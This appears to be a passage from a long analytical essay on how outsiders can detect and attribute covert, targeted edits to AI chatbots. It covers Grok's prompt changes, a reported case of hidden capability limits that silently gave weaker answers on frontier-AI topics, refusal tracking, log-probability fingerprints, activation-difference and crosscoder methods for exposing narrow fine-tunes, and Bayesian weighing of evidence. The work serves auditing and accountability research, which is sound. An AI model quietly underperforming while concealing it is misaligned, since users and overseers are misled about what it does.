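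Unprompted Grok, a version without these instructions that xAI sold to businesses, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The Decoder compares them to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests much of the public bot's slant came from its instructions.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData (2025) and heise online both report this shift to the left, whereas The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on those subjects.

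If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the count alone is weak evidence of a general move to the right, because 35 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 31% of the time. The division by subject is more informative, because random movement wouldn't normally move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

The leftward answers also show that the direction of a shift is an unreliable guide to intent. Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too "woke", so it's very unlikely that xAI wanted it to move left on abortion. Someone who had followed only the abortion questions would have found a real shift, caused by a deliberate change to the prompt, but could easily have attributed the wrong motive to xAI. The leftward movement was presumably a side effect of broad instructions about the media and political correctness, and some of the rightward movement may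 have been too.

eWeek, citing the Times, quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as saying of Grok, "It's not that easy to control." He pointed out that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

### Changes with no matching instruction

In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok had previously named Trump and Musk, but now it answered that the largest source was difficult to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded. The Decoder concluded that xAI had probably modified both models on purpose.

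xAI didn't admit to an edit this time. The Decoder later reported that, according to the company, the prompt had not changed, and suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

This resembles the February case in its subject and in the people it protects, so The Decoder's suspicion is understandable. Two models with different weights are also unlikely to have drifted to the same position independently. But they could have shared search results, and by April those results would have included two months of news about Grok's remarks on Musk. Grok had also become more cautious about climate change and Trump's treatment of democratic institutions, so the change wasn't confined to misinformation. Fortune had received the old answer on about 24 February, so the new one could have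 appeared at any point in the next seven weeks. A targeted edit is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than in February.

Retrieved material is an especially plausible alternative explanation for Grok's climate answers. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports one expert's estimate that about 10% of Grok's claims on the subject were misleading, and notes that Grok takes in posts from X, where climate denial is common.

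Grok 4 probably had no instruction to look up Musk's opinions on political questions, although its behavior suggested one. It looked them up when asked controversial questions, but not when asked for the best type of mango. The Decoder found no such rule in the system prompt, which called for sources representing all sides. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that Grok looked up Musk's opinions because it "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

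xAI gave a similar explanation. Asked what it thought, the model would reason that an AI has no opinions, and would then look up what xAI or Musk had said. In mid-July, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and published the change on GitHub, where Willison found it. The habit had looked like a targeted edit, but the only edit that anyone has documented was the one meant to stop it. eWeek reports that a July update told Grok to give Musk's posts extra weight, which doesn't match the prompt The Decoder examined. eWeek also attributes the Hitler posts to a rogue employee, whom xAI didn't blame for them, so its account of July needs caution.

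### A restriction in the documentation but not in the answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions on several subjects. A classifier passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified when this happened. Fable 5 itself answered requests about building frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them, but it answered less well than it could, and users were not notified.

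The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It lists three ways Anthropic could weaken the answers: modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of weights, or using steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

Researchers found the restriction within hours by reading the document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as a paragraph buried in 319 pages and reports Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester sending typical requests would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Counting refusals would not reveal the restriction, because the model would answer the affected request with worse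 advice than it could have given instead of refusing.

A tester who already suspected that this subject was affected would have had a better chance of detecting the intervention. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other leading models. If it had shown that lead in most kinds of programming but no lead in building training systems, the gap would have been suspicious but not conclusive, because new models often improve more at some tasks than at others.

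The visible restrictions are much easier to measure. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available to selected partners without the relevant safeguards, so comparing the two is like changing Grok's prompt while keeping the model fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Where the classifiers don't trigger, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score about the same. The difference on cybersecurity therefore comes from the safeguards, not from training. Most outsiders couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5.

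A plain refusal is even easier to detect. Google's Gemini rarely responds to questions about sensitive subjects such as elections, according to the Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*. A few questions are enough to find such a restriction, but not to determine when it began.

Anthropic dropped the hidden limits almost immediately. On 10 June a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, and by 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card. Anthropic's apps now sent requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model and notified the user. The API blocked these requests by default and returned a reason.

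Someone who had sent the same questions to the API every day would have recorded a sudden rise in refusals when this change took effect. The rise would have been narrow and the result of a deliberate decision, but Anthropic had already restricted the subject, and the change only made that restriction visible. A jump in refusals can therefore show when a provider changed how it enforces a policy without showing when the policy began.

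### How the confirmed cases came to light

| Case | How outsiders found it | Effect on other subjects | Time before the company changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Users read the instruction | None reported | About a week at most |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Grok raised the subject unprompted | Very wide | Less than a day |
| Hitler posts, July 2025 | Grok posted them publicly | Wide | 16 hours, by xAI's account |
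| Hidden limits on AI development, June 2026 | Researchers read the system card | About 0.03% of traffic affected in all | One to two days |

In all four cases, the company could change the behaviour quickly because it came from instructions or safeguards around a finished model. Outsiders found the two narrow cases by reading a text and the two wide ones by noticing bizarre replies, rather than through statistical monitoring of a single subject.

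None of these changes lasted long, because people noticed them and the resulting scandal ended them. An edit that nobody notices may stay in place for months, so the confirmed cases are very weak evidence of how long targeted edits usually last.

Clumsy edits are also the most likely to be caught. Suppose companies make 100 targeted edits, 10 of them clumsy. If outsiders confirm five of the clumsy edits and only one of the other 90, five of the six known cases will be clumsy, even though only 10 of the 100 edits were. The February case shows why subtler edits are harder to catch. An instruction to ignore certain sources leaves material out of an answer without adding any odd sentences, and this one was discovered only because a user obtained the prompt.

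xAI's prominence among these cases is partly a result of the same process. Its bot replies in public, its owner announces some of his complaints and promises on X, and it has published its prompts since May 2025. A company with a private chatbot and a secret prompt could make the same edits with much less risk of exposure. The record is good evidence that xAI changed Grok's instructions often, but poor evidence that other companies did so less.

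Companies also choose what to admit. Citing a faulty update or an employee who acted alone is less embarrassing than citing a decision by management, and outsiders usually can't check the explanation. Edits that management approved and nobody leaked are probably the hardest to confirm, so they will be rare among known cases however common they are.

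## Which part of the system changed, and can records show why?

Even when a company admits nothing, outsiders can work out roughly which part of its system changed by varying one part and holding the others fixed, as the New York Times did with Grok's published prompts. With most systems, testers can use only the versions, settings and error messages that the provider makes available.

### Comparing versions, services and settings

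The cleanest way to compare an old part with a new one is to run them side by side. Dai and colleagues did this with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which developers can call on its own and which still had a legacy version available in the summer of 2025. Out of the same 3,774 Wikipedia items, the legacy version flagged 12 and the current version flagged 90. No language model took part in the test, so the whole difference came from the classifier. The current version then flagged 89 or 90 items in every complete round from late June to 1 September, so OpenAI probably did not change it over those months.

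Testers can help identify which part of a system changed by running an old snapshot of a language model alongside a new one. If both start refusing on the same day, the cause is probably something they share, such as a filter. Providers retire old snapshots, but another host may keep them longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. That gave testers another 143 days, though a host may add its own filters.

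Comparing the chat app with the API helps show whether the change lies in the layers around the model. A shift that appears only in the app suggests a new system prompt, filter or search tool. Or the app may have received a newer model first, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

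The tester needs to send many requests to each service, because some faults affect only a fraction of them. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A test of ten requests would have a 17% chance of missing a fault that affects 16% of requests.

If a shift disappears when the tester switches off web search, either the web pages changed or the provider changed how the system chooses them. A tester who saved the earlier pages can look them up by hand and compare them with the saved copies. If they're still online and unaltered but the system no longer retrieves them, the selection has changed.

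A small change in settings can also change a model's answers. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' models behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, for reasons he can't explain. A tester who uses temperature 0 in March and 0.01 in April could therefore find a difference that has nothing to do with the subject.

Differences between languages can also be revealing. When Dai and colleagues first asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Taiwan, in February 2025, it refused to answer in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. A word list that nobody had extended to Russian would produce this gap, and so would safety training that carried over to some languages better than others.

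By April, DeepSeek's response to the text about Taiwan had changed from a refusal to a passage calling the island an "inalienable part of China". A filter seldom produces new prose, so this looks more like a change to the model or its instructions. That summer, the API name deepseek-chat pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324. If 0324 is a date, the new weights date from between the two tests, and running the older version on the same text would show whether they caused the change.

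### Error codes and stock wording

A refusal's form can show which part of the system produced it. Language models usually vary their wording, whereas a filter tends to return the same message every time. DeepSeek's API often rejected AI Watchman's correctly formatted requests as invalid, with error code 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". Such an error comes from the software around the model. GPT-5's refusals also included error codes, with a message about limiting access "for safety reasons" that OpenAI's API documentation didn't list. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary prose.

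DeepSeek refused similar shares of the pages on subjects sensitive in China in Chinese and in English. But the Chinese refusals typically came as error codes, while in English the model sometimes wrote the refusal itself. One policy may therefore work through several parts of a system. Testers should count error codes and written refusals separately, since a jump in only the error codes would point to a change in the filter.

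Identical wording is weaker evidence of a filter than an error code is, because training can also teach a model a stock phrase. Raising the temperature helps to tell the two apart, since a model's wording will usually start to vary, at least after the first sentence, while a filter's message will stay the same.

### Fingerprints and topic answers together

A fingerprint test and a topic series measure different things, so their combined result narrows the possible causes.

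| | Answers on the topic moved | Answers on the topic stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| **Fingerprint moved** | New weights, a new system prompt or another general change, with the topic as either its target or a side effect | A change that doesn't visibly affect this topic, such as new hardware |
| **Fingerprint stayed still** | A filter or router rule that the topic triggers, a change too small for the fingerprint test, or noise in the topic series | No sign of a change, though a filter could still affect other topics |

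An unchanged fingerprint with changed answers is the most interesting result for a suspected edit, but also the easiest to misread. It points to a rule triggered by the topic only if both tests covered the same service on the same dates, the fingerprint test was sensitive enough to detect retraining, and the change in answers persists when the tester repeats the prompts.

GPT-4.1 seems to fit this description in August and September 2025. AI Watchman recorded more refusals on Israel and then on abortion, while *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* flagged no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The paper charts two weeks of GPT-4.1's log probabilities from August, so the tracker was following the model that month. The paper also dates a new minimum output length for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter to within one hour on 24 September, which suggests that the hourly requests were still running. The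 tracker therefore probably covered early September too, when refusals on abortion rose.

However, the two projects used different services. AI Watchman sent its requests through OpenAI's Batch API, which handles large jobs and returns the results later, while the tracker sent one short request every hour. OpenAI may run the two services on different machines or with different software, and a change to the batch service alone would not have shown up in the tracker's data.

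A bigger limitation is that the tracker raised an alarm only when the log probabilities moved by more than 1.0 on average. Suppose retraining made four of 20 candidate tokens about seven times more or less likely, moving each of their log probabilities by 2, and left the other 16 alone. The average movement would be only 0.4, so the tracker would raise no alarm. The lack of an alarm is therefore good evidence against a large general change to GPT-4.1, but much weaker evidence against light retraining.

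The wording of GPT-4.1's refusals makes a simple filter unlikely. Dai and colleagues needed a list of 38 phrases, from "quite lengthy" to "a very large block of text", to recognise the refusals that cited length. A filter with one fixed message wouldn't produce that variety. A router that sent pages about Israel to a more cautious model could, and so could an extra instruction that the system added only to those requests.

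Noise could still plausibly explain the Israel result, but it's a less convincing explanation for abortion, where the repeated runs supported a rise in refusals. If that rise was real, the cause could have been light retraining, a change to the batch service or a rule that the subject triggered. The published results don't strongly favour any of these.

Someone could use the permutation test, without the threshold of 1.0, to compare the tracker's stored log probabilities for GPT-4.1 from mid-August with those from early September. If this more sensitive test found no difference, retraining would become much less likely. A difference would be harder to interpret, because new hardware can also shift log probabilities.

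### Looking inside open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a tester can run two versions privately, without a provider's filter, router or search tool. If the shift in answers remains, it comes from the weights, but if it disappears, the service around the model probably caused it.

The hosting company Replicate makes this kind of check easier by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployment, and by keeping older versions available. Two deployments with the same hash are bit-for-bit identical. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other providers and hosts they examined.

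Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows that training changed them, but billions of small differences don't show which subject the training affected. Their total size is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because LoRA changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

It's more useful to compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to recover the subject of a fine-tune without seeing the training data. The researchers fed 10,000 random texts to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

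d(j) = average over all texts of [h_new(j) − h_old(j)]

Here h(j) is the list of activations at token j. The texts have little in common, so differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out. This leaves a constant bias that fine-tuning has added to the model's processing of all text, including text unrelated to the training.

The researchers turned this bias into words in two main ways. First, they inserted it into the model while the model processed a simple prompt, and checked which tokens became likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added a scaled-up version of the bias to the model's activations as it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started to write about a method for baking cakes.

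The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts or harmful advice. One had learned to love cats by training only on sequences of numbers. A person reading its training data would have found nothing about cats, but the activation differences produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given the activation results did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of each model's training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

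The traces in these test models were easy to detect because the training was so narrow. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias, although in some cases the model also learned what it was meant to learn less well. Commercial developers train on many subjects at once, so a political edit within a normal release would probably leave a much fainter trace. A clear trace of one subject is therefore good evidence of narrow training on it, but failing to find a trace is weak evidence against an edit.

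Another method, the crosscoder, can compare models with different designs. It is a network that learns one shared dictionary of features (recurring patterns in activations) for two models, and it can show which features belong to only one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a Qwen model from Alibaba with a Llama model from Meta. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama.

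The researchers then strengthened or weakened these features. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square when its feature was unchanged, wrote something like propaganda when the feature was strengthened, and gave a more truthful answer when it was weakened. Across 30 prompts for each feature, scored by another language model, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

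This shows that Qwen's weights can produce the refusal without an outside filter, but not how the behaviour got into the weights. Alibaba could have trained Qwen to refuse, or the model could have absorbed a political slant from Chinese state media, as Llama did in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The study also compared two companies' models, so it can't show when a change happened. Applying a similar method to successive versions of Qwen could show when such a feature appeared.

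### Separating training data from intervention

When a model's weights are private, comparing its answers in different languages can help show whether training data or developer intervention explains them. In PNAS Nexus in 2026, Pan and Xu reported asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Some of the models came from Chinese developers and some from elsewhere. Text written in Chinese is more likely to have been subject to state censorship, so if training data alone explained the refusals and errors, they should be concentrated in the Chinese answers, whoever built the model. If developers had intervened, their models should also refuse or make errors in English.

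Pan and Xu found that the models from China refused more often and answered less accurately than the other models, and that this gap was larger than the gap between the two languages. This favours intervention over censored training text as the main explanation. Chinese law also gives developers a reason to intervene, since, as Dai and colleagues note, it requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

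However, the inference assumes that a model's English answers depend mostly on English text, and a model can carry what it learned in one language over to another. Developers in China may also choose different English training text from developers elsewhere. And safety training that teaches a model to refuse only in Chinese can also make it refuse in English.

The design also compares models with one another, not with their earlier versions, so it can't show that any model suddenly changed. Nor can it show which part of a system refused, or whether a company was following its own preference or obeying the law. To study a sudden shift, a tester would have to ask the same questions in both languages before and after it. A shift of the same size in both would fit a rule about the subject better than a new batch of Chinese web pages in the training data, but retraining could have the same effect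 if what the model learned in one language carried over strongly to the other.

### What providers put on record

Public records can sometimes quickly settle questions that months of testing can't. When Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another, its changelog named both models and gave the date. Abraham and Bucknall measured how often such records exist. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on up to 29 questions about topics such as versions, changelogs and safety evaluations, and also examined seven hosts. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8.

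Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog or release notes, but these mostly cover launches and prices. OpenAI's developer changelog (2026), for instance, lists the models and endpoints each entry affects, and typical entries announce new image models or a way to place phone calls. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine document changes in behaviour by version, but their own score for this item is three. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a new filter or different refusal behaviour. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a company changed nothing.

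Safety evaluations are more common than behaviour logs, but they are hard to connect to the model that customers use. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one evaluated. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't list which snapshot produced its figures. If a tester found that this snapshot refused more questions on some subject than the card's results suggested, the cause might be a later change, or the results might come from a different version.

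Content policies are also hard to match to model versions, because all nine companies apply them to the whole service rather than to a particular version. The date of a new rule therefore doesn't show which model version it changed, if any.

A published system prompt is more direct evidence because it contains the instruction itself. But outsiders can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. According to xAI, old instructions came back into use by mistake in July 2025. The public file at the time may not have shown them.

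Contracts can prevent testers from filling these gaps. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms, either explicitly or through broad bans on using the service to compete. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a broad ban of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

The scores depend on one rater's judgement. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Access also affected the results, because Meta's hosted service was behind a waiting list for part of the study. A low score means outsiders could find little public evidence, not that the company did something wrong.

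Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for re-examining or disclosing a change. A provider would have to run a full new evaluation if the model's abilities or refusals changed greatly on a fixed set of safety tests, or if a new dangerous ability appeared. It would have to update its documentation if answers drifted by a smaller amount across a large set of prompts. It would have to make a logged disclosure within a fixed time after any change to the parts around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, search or routing. They don't settle on thresholds, and they warn that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests.

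The rule on drift would easily miss a narrow edit. If ten of 1,000 prompts concern one country and the refusal rate on those ten rises by 40 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points. The rule on surrounding parts would be far more useful for investigating a suspected edit, because it would apply even when the average answer barely changed. The resulting log would show which part the provider changed and when, but not necessarily why.

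### From location to intent

Finding the part that changed rules out some explanations. An error message from a filter can't come from randomness in the model's wording, and a router can't cause a shift that persists when the weights are run privately. But even a filter that blocks a subject may not be designed to target it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged a passage about Joe Biden's family because it described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. Among Dai and colleagues' categories, the endpoint most often flagged pages on subjects sensitive in China, and 81.5% of all its flags were for violence. Someone who tracked only pages about Biden or about China could have mistaken a stricter rule on violence for a political one.

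To show intent, an investigator needs evidence of what people at the company were trying to do. This could be a filter's word list that includes particular politicians' names, or a training request for different answers about one country. Internal test results would also help, because companies tend to measure what they hope to change. If a company retrained a model to refuse fewer medical questions and never tested its answers on immigration, a shift on immigration was probably a side effect.

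Most records of such changes are private, so outsiders usually depend on leaks, court orders or people who worked at the company. Testimony needs checking, since a former employee may hold a grudge and a spokesperson has reason to protect the company. A tester can check some of it directly. If an engineer says that the company added a rule about one court case on 3 May, the model's answers about that case should change at about that date, its answers about similar cases should stay much the same, and the change should appear in the part of the system that the engineer described. If all three checks matched, they would support the engineer's account of what the company did, but the only evidence of its reasons would still be the engineer's word, unless a document from the time recorded them.

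## When does the evidence for a targeted edit outweigh ordinary retraining noise?

An outsider who suspects a targeted edit usually has no internal records, only a few pieces of evidence that each fall short of proof. For instance, answers on one subject may have changed sharply shortly after a news event, apparently because of a filter, while answers on control topics barely changed. Bayes' rule combines such evidence by adjusting the prior probability of an edit according to how much more probable each observation would be with an edit than without one.

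### What a small p-value leaves open

Suppose a tester asks two releases the same 2,000 questions on one subject. The newer one refuses more often, and the p-value against "no change" is one in a million. This is strong evidence that the releases differ, but ordinary retraining would also make them differ. If a targeted edit would produce a rise this large 60% of the time and ordinary retraining 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of an edit is only 2. With more questions, the p-value could fall to one in a billion while the ratio stayed at 2.

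*The ASA Statement on p-values* (American Statistical Association, 2016) warns against reading a p-value as the probability that an explanation is true. A p-value describes how well the data fit one assumed explanation, in this case "no change". A small p-value may also mean that the calculation rests on a false assumption, such as that the questions are independent. The test is still worth running, and a later ASA task force defended p-values as valid measures of uncertainty. If the tester can't reject "no change", there may be no shift to explain.

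### A worked example

To find out whether someone edited the subject, the tester has to compare a targeted edit with a specific rival. Here the rival is ordinary retraining, whether of the main model or of its filters, together with measuring noise. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = prior odds × LR(size and narrowness) × LR(timing) × LR(location)

where LR stands for likelihood ratio. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

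Before looking at the answers, the tester estimates a 1 in 200 chance that this release contains a targeted edit on this subject, so the prior odds are 1 to 199. A shift this large and narrow is 20 times as probable with an edit as without one. The shift also matches an event that the tester named in advance, which is 5 times as probable with an edit, and the tester traces it to a filter, which is 4 times as probable with an edit. The last ratio is modest because providers also update filters for general reasons, and outsiders can misjudge where a change occurred.

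The three ratios multiply to 400, so the odds of a targeted edit become 400 to 199, a probability of about 67%. If the tester picked the event afterwards, its ratio might be only 1.6, as discussed under timing. The product then falls to 128 and the probability to about 39%.

| Evidence included so far | Event named in advance | Event picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Large, narrow shift | 9% | 9% |
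| Match with an event | 33% | 14% |
| Change located in a filter | 67% | 39% |

The probability in the second row is only 9%, even though the shift is 20 times as probable with an edit, because few topics are edited. Suppose the same test were run on all 421 of AI Watchman's topics and flagged 60% of edited topics and 3% of the others. With a prior of 1 in 200, about two topics would have been edited. On average, the test would flag 1.3 edited topics and 12.6 unedited ones, so 9% of the flagged topics would have been edited.

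Reporting that "the evidence favours an edit by 400 to 1" may lead readers to think an edit is 400 times as likely as the alternative. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It asks experts to state how strongly their findings support one account over another, and to leave the probability of each account to the court, which hears all the evidence. Testers can similarly publish their likelihood ratios separately, so that readers can apply their own priors.

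SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, recommends a verbal scale for the size of a likelihood ratio, running from "limited" to "very strong" support. An edit that was very improbable before the evidence was considered can remain improbable even when the evidence strongly supports it.

### Where the prior comes from

With a prior of 1 in 2,000, the same evidence gives a 17% probability of a targeted edit if the tester named the event in advance and 6% if not. With a prior of 1 in 20, the figures are 95% and 87%. In this example, a tenfold error in the prior therefore matters more than whether the tester named the event in advance.

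No public record shows how often companies edit single subjects, and the confirmed cases can't be used to estimate a rate because clumsy edits are overrepresented among them. A tester can still calculate how many edits a prior implies. If a prior of 1 in 200 applied to every AI Watchman topic, each release would contain about two targeted edits. That may be far too many for a list that includes subjects like news audience demographics, but too few if the list covered only subjects on which a company faces lawsuits or political pressure.

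The prior should therefore depend on the company and the subject. xAI changed Grok's instructions on political subjects repeatedly in 2025, so a prior of 1 in 5 that a targeted edit caused a new shift in Grok's answers about Musk would be defensible. The evidence in the example would then raise that probability to 97%, even if the tester picked the event afterwards. But a tester who bases the prior on Grok's past edits can't also count those edits as evidence.

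The tester also has to choose the prior before seeing the result. After searching 421 topics and finding a jump on abortion, a tester could reason that abortion was always a likely target because it is controversial, but might have found an equally good reason to suspect an edit on vaccines or gun control if the jump had appeared there.

### When pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose 40% of targeted edits are in filters, compared with 10% of ordinary changes, which gives the ratio of 4 in the example. But filters are good at producing narrow shifts, so among the ordinary changes that cause a large, narrow shift, perhaps 30% are in filters. If the figure for targeted edits stays at 40%, the ratio for finding the change in a filter is only 1.3, because the narrowness of the shift had already made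 a filter more likely. The probability of a targeted edit then falls from 67% to about 40%.

Overlap can also strengthen a case. With one seven-day window and fortnightly tests, an unrelated shift has a 5.8% chance of matching the event, so a timing ratio of 5 means that 29% of targeted edits would match it. Suppose half of all targeted edits involve retraining, which takes too long for the window, so they match only by chance. The other half, which are quicker, must then match about 52% of the time. Once the tester has traced the change to a filter, which a provider can change quickly, the timing ratio rises to about 9. With both corrections, the probability is about 55%.

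Testers will rarely know these conditional rates, but they can report a range. If timing and location add no evidence beyond the size and narrowness of the shift, the probability of a targeted edit is 9%. If all three pieces of evidence are independent, it's 67%. A case that is convincing only at the top of the range needs new evidence, preferably from a source that could have contradicted the existing evidence. Ten more screenshots from the day of the shift wouldn't be enough, because one faulty server could have produced them all.

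### A general policy change as the rival

The side effects of a general policy, for example on graphic violence or unverified claims, can explain a sudden, narrow shift in a filter about as well as a targeted edit can. Ordinary retraining is therefore often not the best alternative explanation.

The timing of a shift may not distinguish a targeted edit from a broader change. Dai and colleagues point out that OpenAI announced a moderation policy favouring "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a new US administration took office. A tester who found a shift on one contested subject that month could have linked it to the change of government, when the cause was a policy covering many subjects.

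Suppose there was also a 1 in 20 chance that the release contained a general policy change that affects the subject. The ratios in this table, again illustrative, compare each explanation with ordinary retraining.

| | Targeted edit | General policy change | Ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5% | 5% | 94.5% |
| Size and narrowness | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Match with the named event | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
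| Located in a filter | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability after the evidence | 37% | 46% | 17% |

The evidence still favours a targeted edit over a general policy change by a factor of 8, but a general policy change was ten times as probable to begin with. The chance of a targeted edit therefore drops from 67% to 37%, although the tester's observations are the same. Treating retraining as the only alternative will overstate the case for an edit whenever general policy changes are common.

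The best way to distinguish a targeted edit from a general policy is to test other subjects that the policy should also affect. GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's "Tech bro" page, which has a section on the group's political influence and alignment with Trump. The refusal cited recent claims about real people that the model couldn't verify. Someone who followed only pages about Trump's allies might suspect a political rule. If unverified claims were the reason, GPT-5 should also refuse pages with equally recent claims about athletes or film stars. Dai and colleagues found that it repeated many pages about public figures and recent events, so the stated reason can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't establish a political rule.

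Suppose the tester in the example checks such controls and finds that they didn't change. If this result is equally probable under a targeted edit and ordinary retraining, but only a tenth as probable under a general policy, the probability of a targeted edit rises from 37% to 63%. This nearly reverses the drop caused by adding a general policy as a rival explanation.

### The auditors' case and the sceptics' case

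Auditors argue that an unexplained shift on a subject of public importance entitles outsiders to an explanation, even if they can't prove an edit. An engineer with access to the deployment log could often find out in an hour what an outsider couldn't in months, and the company alone decides how much of that log to publish. On this view, requiring proof first would protect the companies that disclose least. Dai and colleagues argue that secrecy prevents accountability even if the changes they observed had nothing to do with politics.

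A company's refusal to answer is weak evidence of an edit because companies rarely explain changes of any kind. If companies stay silent 95% of the time when they have made a targeted edit and 80% when they haven't, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Sceptics reply that the calculation gives guesses a false precision. The prior is unknown, and small errors in the ratios multiply. If each of the three ratios in the first example is half what the tester believes, their product falls from 400 to 50 and the probability from 67% to 20%. Testers also publish the most striking topic they find, and when there is a lot of news, they can find a possible motive for almost any shift. A company can't easily clear itself, since people who suspect a secret instruction may not believe its denial.

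These objections are better reasons not to accuse a provider than not to question it. Even a 9% chance of an undisclosed edit on a subject like voting information justifies an email to the provider and another round of tests. A 67% chance does not justify a headline stating that the company censored the subject, because if the estimates were accurate, about one such headline in three would be wrong.

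### Edits that leave no sudden shift

A provider can also change a model's answers on a subject gradually, without causing a jump. Suppose it raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points in each of six releases, from 10% to 40%. If version noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, a change at least that large occurs by chance in about a third of releases, so no single step looks suspicious. The total rise of 30 points would stand out more, because even if random movements accumulate from one release to the next, their standard deviation over six releases is only about 12 points. But the tester would have no single date to compare with an event, and a slow general trend might explain the rise.

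A major release can hide a targeted edit. GPT-5 refused fewer pages than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic that Dai and colleagues followed. If OpenAI had also trained it specifically to answer more questions on one of those topics, the drop in refusals there would have looked like part of the general fall. An edit might also keep answers on one subject unchanged while answers on all the others change, and the tester would then need to ask why that subject had not changed too.

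Some restrictions were in place before measurement began. DeepSeek's chatbot already refused many pages on subjects sensitive in China when AI Watchman started, so a test that looks only for change would detect nothing as long as the refusal rate held steady.

Finding no shift should lower the probability of an edit less than many people would expect. A test that flags 60% of edited topics and 3% of the others misses 40% of the edited ones and passes 97% of the rest, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. If a credible leak had made an edit 50% likely, a negative result would reduce that to 29%. The test may catch far fewer than 60% of edits when a provider is trying to avoid attention.

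### How American courts infer a purpose

Courts have long had to judge from circumstantial evidence why an organisation made a decision. In US discrimination law, the standard list of relevant evidence comes from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer had asked a Chicago suburb to rezone 15 acres for 190 subsidised homes, which it expected to be racially integrated. At the time, 27 of the suburb's roughly 64,000 residents were black. Its board voted 6 to 1 against the request.

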